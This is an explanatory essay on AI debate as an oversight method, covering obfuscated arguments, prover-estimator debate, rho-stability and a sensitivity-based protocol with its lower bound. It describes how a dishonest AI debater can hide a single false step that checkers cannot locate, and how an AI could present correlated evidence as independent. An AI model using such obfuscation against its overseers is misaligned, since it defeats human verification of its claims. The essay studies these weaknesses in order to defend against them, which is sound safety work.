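Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had factored. The honest debater can run a quick test showing that the number isn't prime. The dishonest debater says that it is prime, picks some number X, and claims that there is no factor below X and none above it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), uses a version with many intervals. If the dishonest debater divides the possible values of the smaller factor into 1,000 intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor,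 exactly one of the 1,000 claims is false. An honest debater who could always identify the false claim could keep narrowing the interval until they had factored the number.

The puzzle of deduction is a practical problem here. RSA-2048 determines its own factors, just as the map of Königsberg determines that nobody can cross each bridge exactly once. Everyone in the debate accepts the number and the rules of arithmetic, so learning which interval contains the factor would give them no semantic information. A judge who thought all 1,000 intervals equally likely would still gain about 10 bits, but finding the right interval would take a search that needs more computation than either the judge or the honest debater has.

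The difference in difficulty between finding a certificate and checking it normally helps the verifier, but in this debate it helps the liar. The false step is a certificate that the argument fails, because the judge can check it quickly once someone points to it, but the honest debater has to find it first.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect RSA-2048 to cause trouble in practice, because the honest debater can reply that testing for primes is easy and factoring is hard. Failing to find a factor is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one, but the proof that the test works is much shorter, so failing to find a mistake in it is strong evidence that it is sound.

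Honest and dishonest physics arguments were harder to tell apart. Honest ones were also long, and a single error could ruin them. In two examples, the debaters needed about 30 claims to write out less than half of an honest argument. The largest disagreement over any one claim was between almost 100% and 96%, so the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater, which is hard for someone who doesn't know the subject.

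An expert may also be unable to explain to a judge why an argument looks suspicious. For example, someone who has solved many physics problems may just feel that a certain approach is messy. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes mentioned the similar case of an AI model that relies on a rule of thumb because it worked on all its training data. To check this in a debate, someone would have to go through the training data.

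Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate could establish conclusions whose full argument is far too long to write out, but they came to think this was too optimistic. If people can't rely on debaters to find faults, they can trust an argument only when a random search would find a fault if there were one, either because the argument is short or because it fails only if many of its steps are false.

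One proposed fix for debate is to test whether Alice can answer the questions she claims to have answered. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains how this might work for factoring. Bob multiplies two primes he chose and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain interval. If the copy confidently says no when Bob knows there is one, he has caught Alice claiming knowledge she lacks. But Bob can't always produce a problem whose answer he knows. For example, it is hard to make even one of cryptography's "proof-of-work" puzzles together with its solution. A reader also pointed out that the copy could reply that it doesn't know. According to the post's reply, nobody yet knew how to make this protocol work.

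### Why amplification has the same problem

Amplification needs correct answers to its smaller questions, though it doesn't need an opponent to find a fault. Suppose a person wants to know whether RSA-2048 is prime, splits the range of possible factors into 1,000 intervals, and asks a copy of the model whether each interval contains a factor. The best answer any copy can give is "probably no factor here", which is right for 999 of the intervals. The person combines the answers and wrongly concludes that the number is prime.

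The mistakes in the tree of 1,365 questions were accidental, and a better model would make fewer. Here a better model wouldn't help unless it could factor the number, because the fault is in the decomposition, which turned an easy question into many hard ones. Barnes makes this point in a comment on the 2020 post. She adds that people sometimes have to unpack the whole tree to tell a bad decomposition with a wrong answer from a good one with a right answer.

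### Making the prover find the fault

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' solution is prover-estimator debate. Bob only has to estimate how likely each step in Alice's argument is to be true, rather than point to a false one, and Alice has to show that his probabilities are wrong.

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the claim under debate is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into sub-claims that together settle it.
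3. Bob gives a probability for each sub-claim. He can also state how they are linked, for instance that exactly one is false.
4. A program compares Bob's new probabilities with his old one. If they imply that the claim is more likely than he said, and Alice called his figure too low, she gains the difference and he loses it. If she chose the wrong direction, she loses the difference and he gains it.
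5. Alice picks the sub-claim to debate next. She does best to pick the one where Bob's probability is furthest from the truth.
6. Once a claim is small enough for a person to judge, the person's verdict replaces Bob's new probabilities in the comparison, and the debate ends.

At the start, Alice can also win a small reward for agreeing with Bob. The program randomly draws "true" or "false" using his opening probability, and she gets the reward if the draw matches her answer.

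The argument with 1,000 steps shows how this protects Bob. Suppose Alice splits her false conclusion into ten sub-claims, one of those into ten more, and one of those into ten single steps. Bob knows the conclusion is false but doesn't know where the fault is.

| Round | Bob's probability for each sub-claim |
|---|---|
| Opening | 0% for the conclusion |
| First split | 90% |
| Second split | 99% |
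| Third split | 99.9% |

His probabilities are consistent from round to round, so Alice gains nothing from the comparisons. If she bets at the end that 99.9% is too low, she gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other, so her average gain is zero. It is also zero if she bets that 99.9% is too high. She can profit only if she knows something about where the fault is, and she doesn't know this in an obfuscated argument.

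### Why the argument has to be stable

Suppose instead that Alice is honest and all 1,000 steps are true. A dishonest Bob can give the same probabilities as in the table. Alice then wins her last bet every time but gains only 0.001, even though Bob was completely wrong about the conclusion. If every round had the same stakes, Bob would lose 0.001 by lying, and Alice would miss out on an opening reward of 1.

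The protocol therefore multiplies the stakes by a factor ρ (rho) each round. With ρ = 10, the opening reward is only 0.0001 of the final stake, so Bob loses more by lying than he saves. But the rewards for honesty are now so small that it takes about a thousand debates or more to notice them, and by then people could have checked every step.

The protocol is useful when a smaller ρ is enough. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a decomposition ρ-stable if, for every ε, it meets this condition:

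if each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion drawn from them is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε

This has to hold however the errors are linked. If a conclusion needs all ten of its sub-claims to be true, ρ is 10, because each sub-claim can have only a 10% chance of being false while the conclusion is certainly false. ρ can be much smaller if the conclusion needs only a majority of them to be true.

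Brown-Cohen and colleagues then prove two guarantees. First, an honest prover who has a ρ-stable argument and can answer every sub-claim in it earns at least a certain positive amount on average, whatever the estimator does. Second, for any dishonest prover, there is an estimator of limited size that keeps the prover's average reward close to what its correct answers alone would earn. The second guarantee doesn't require stability. A prover with a true but unstable argument loses, so the protocol may reject true conclusions, but it doesn't reward false ones. Training that reaches the right equilibrium would therefore produce a prover that answers almost all questions correctly.

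The limit on the estimator's size can be very large because it includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of sub-claims in each split. This factor is 512 for three sub-claims and about a billion for ten. The proof constructs the estimator by adjusting its probabilities whenever a test based on Alice can distinguish them from the truth, which requires knowing the truth. So the proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but gives no practical way to find one. AISI lists this among its open problems and suspects that the exponential-time construction is unavoidable.

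The two sides must also be about equally capable. When a reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't, Irving answered that in the theory both have the same skills. Bob might find the flaw by reading Alice's thoughts, but if she is a much stronger model, she may be able to make arguments he can't handle.

(The theorem has needed repair once already. The first version defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which made the main proof wrong. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and they are now co-authors of the July 2026 version.)

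### Whether this changes the problem

Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) summary in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes praised the mathematics but said that people shouldn't change their views much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. A judge could always have stayed safe by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty in 2020 was to stay safe without also rejecting honest arguments that are long and fragile, and prover-estimator debate rejects those too. She didn't think the method solved the original examples, and she found the title "Avoiding Obfuscation" a bit misleading.

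Barnes sees two remaining hopes. The first is that obfuscated arguments are rare in practice, perhaps because they are hard to build or because most of what debaters know has a short, stable argument behind it. The honest debaters in her experiments may also have used poor tactics, and might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. The second hope is that someone finds a protocol for recognising when debaters could spot a flaw if there were one. People could then trust some long and fragile arguments.

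Irving agreed with her. He and Brown-Cohen had already written that their paper doesn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments. Jacob Pfau, who works with Irving on debate, thought many people should still revise their views, because they may not have realised that the problem affects only which true conclusions debate can establish.

Barnes seems right about the main point, since the theorem shows what happens if stable arguments exist, not how common they are. But the theorem does add something to a policy of rejecting whatever looks suspicious, because the rewards discourage obfuscated arguments without anyone having to recognise them.

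We have little evidence so far on whether models can learn to play this way. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models as prover and estimator on questions about long texts. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, the prover hardly changed, and the prover's sub-claims often had little to do with the claim it was supposed to split. Training a model with 8 billion parameters for 120 rounds took four days. Guan and Hou don't think their results refute the theory, and they didn't test arguments with hidden flaws. Models this small are also a poor guide to what the best models of late 2026 could learn. The experiment mainly shows that correct incentives don't guarantee that training will work.

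### A simpler protocol and a limit on all of them

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a protocol that achieves more with simpler rules. Alice again splits her claim into sub-claims and now states an answer to each. If Bob shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the sub-claims, meaning that ρ is above an agreed limit, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random, and the debate continues on that one until a person can judge it.

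Suppose that Alice claims most of 60 studies support a drug, and says that 40 of them do. If no majority really supports it, at least ten of those 40 must be misreported. Bob doesn't know which, but a random choice among the 40 finds one at least a quarter of the time, which corresponds to ρ = 4. For other kinds of argument, a standard calculation tells him how often to pick each sub-claim, and he finds a false one with probability at least 1/ρ. Over d rounds, he catches a false conclusion with probability at least

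1 / ρᵈ

With ρ = 4 and three rounds, one debate has a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false conclusion, so 293 debates would catch it with 99% probability. The full tree has 60³ = 216,000 claims at the bottom.

This protocol's guarantee holds for each question, rather than on average over many questions as in the older protocol. Honesty is also each side's best strategy whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's in complicated ways, which makes training harder. Bob's job is also easier in this protocol, because he has to understand how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims but doesn't have to estimate whether they are true.

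Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better. To be right with probability 1 − ε, a checker needs at least

(1 − 2ε) × ρᵈ

human judgments. The argument with 1,000 necessary steps has ρ = 10 and d = 3, so a checker that wants to be right 99% of the time needs at least 980 judgments. This is why Li and colleagues call their protocol instance-optimal. It comes close to the lowest possible cost for each particular question, not just for the hardest ones.

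The limit applies even if an honest Bob helps the judge, but it assumes that human judgment is an oracle. Sum-check avoids such limits because it works from an exact formula. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could read the "code" behind human judgment in the same way. They are more hopeful that Bob could use what he knows about the subject, or that some weaker assumption about human judgment would help.

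Their protocol still needs Alice to find a stable decomposition and to know the answers to its sub-claims. It also treats the person's verdicts as the truth, so it can't correct a mistake that people make consistently.

### Chains and independent evidence

How useful this is depends on which ordinary arguments are stable. The value of ρ follows from what it would take to overturn the conclusion.

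| Argument | What would overturn it | ρ | ρ³, for three such rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three lines of evidence, each enough alone | all three are wrong | 1 | 1 |
| A majority of 60 studies, with 40 in favour | ten of the 40 are wrong | 4 | 64 |
| The same studies, plus one necessary assumption | the assumption is wrong, or ten of the 40 are | 5 | 125 |
| A chain of ten necessary steps | any step is wrong | 10 | 1,000 |
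| A majority of 99 papers, with 50 in favour | any one of the 50 is wrong | 50 | 125,000 |

The last row comes from Li and colleagues, who think people should be suspicious of a conclusion that depends on fuzzy judgments and would change if one of those judgments changed. That suspicion is reasonable for a survey of the literature but less so for the thousand-passage contract, because a careful lawyer has no more robust argument to offer.

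AISI points out that most real arguments include at least one fragile point. For example, someone may first have to spell out what a vague question means, and if they get this wrong, they collect evidence about a different question. In the third row, a single fragile point raises ρ only from 4 to 5, which suggests that it doesn't make checking much harder, though it can still make the conclusion wrong.

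A reviewer who reads a large program may be sure that it contains bugs without being able to find one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the programmer should then have to supply enough tests to make the program's correctness likely even if the reviewer doubts any one of them. If the programmer can't do this, the reviewer can give the programmer's claims low probabilities and reject the program without finding a bug.

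Stability is different from reliability. The next table assumes that each step, or each of the 40 favourable studies, has a 10% chance of being wrong.

| How the errors are linked | Chance that a chain of ten steps fails | Chance that the majority of studies fails |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 65% | 0.5% |
| All wrong together, or none | 10% | 10% |
| Linked in the worst possible way | 100% | 40% |

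If errors are independent, the studies are far more reliable than the chain. But if all 40 studies rely on the same faulty data, they provide no more evidence than one. The worst case for the chain is an obfuscated argument, in which exactly one step is always false. The worst case for the studies is limited to 40% because ρ is 4.

A verifier who sees 40 studies therefore also needs to know where they came from. AISI warns that an AI system could supply many pieces of evidence that look independent but come from one source, and that human judges tend to share the same biases. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a person given three pieces of evidence can tell if they are independent. Nobody seems to have tested this in a debate.

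Mathematical proofs are the clearest example of chains in which every step is necessary, but a kernel can check all their steps with little compute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for the mathematical parts of an argument and debate for the parts that combine uncertain evidence. This division leaves out long chains of informal judgments, such as a legal argument that fails if any one of its readings of earlier cases is wrong. If nobody can find a more stable argument for the same conclusion, and nobody can tell which step is weak, someone has to read nearly all of the original argument.
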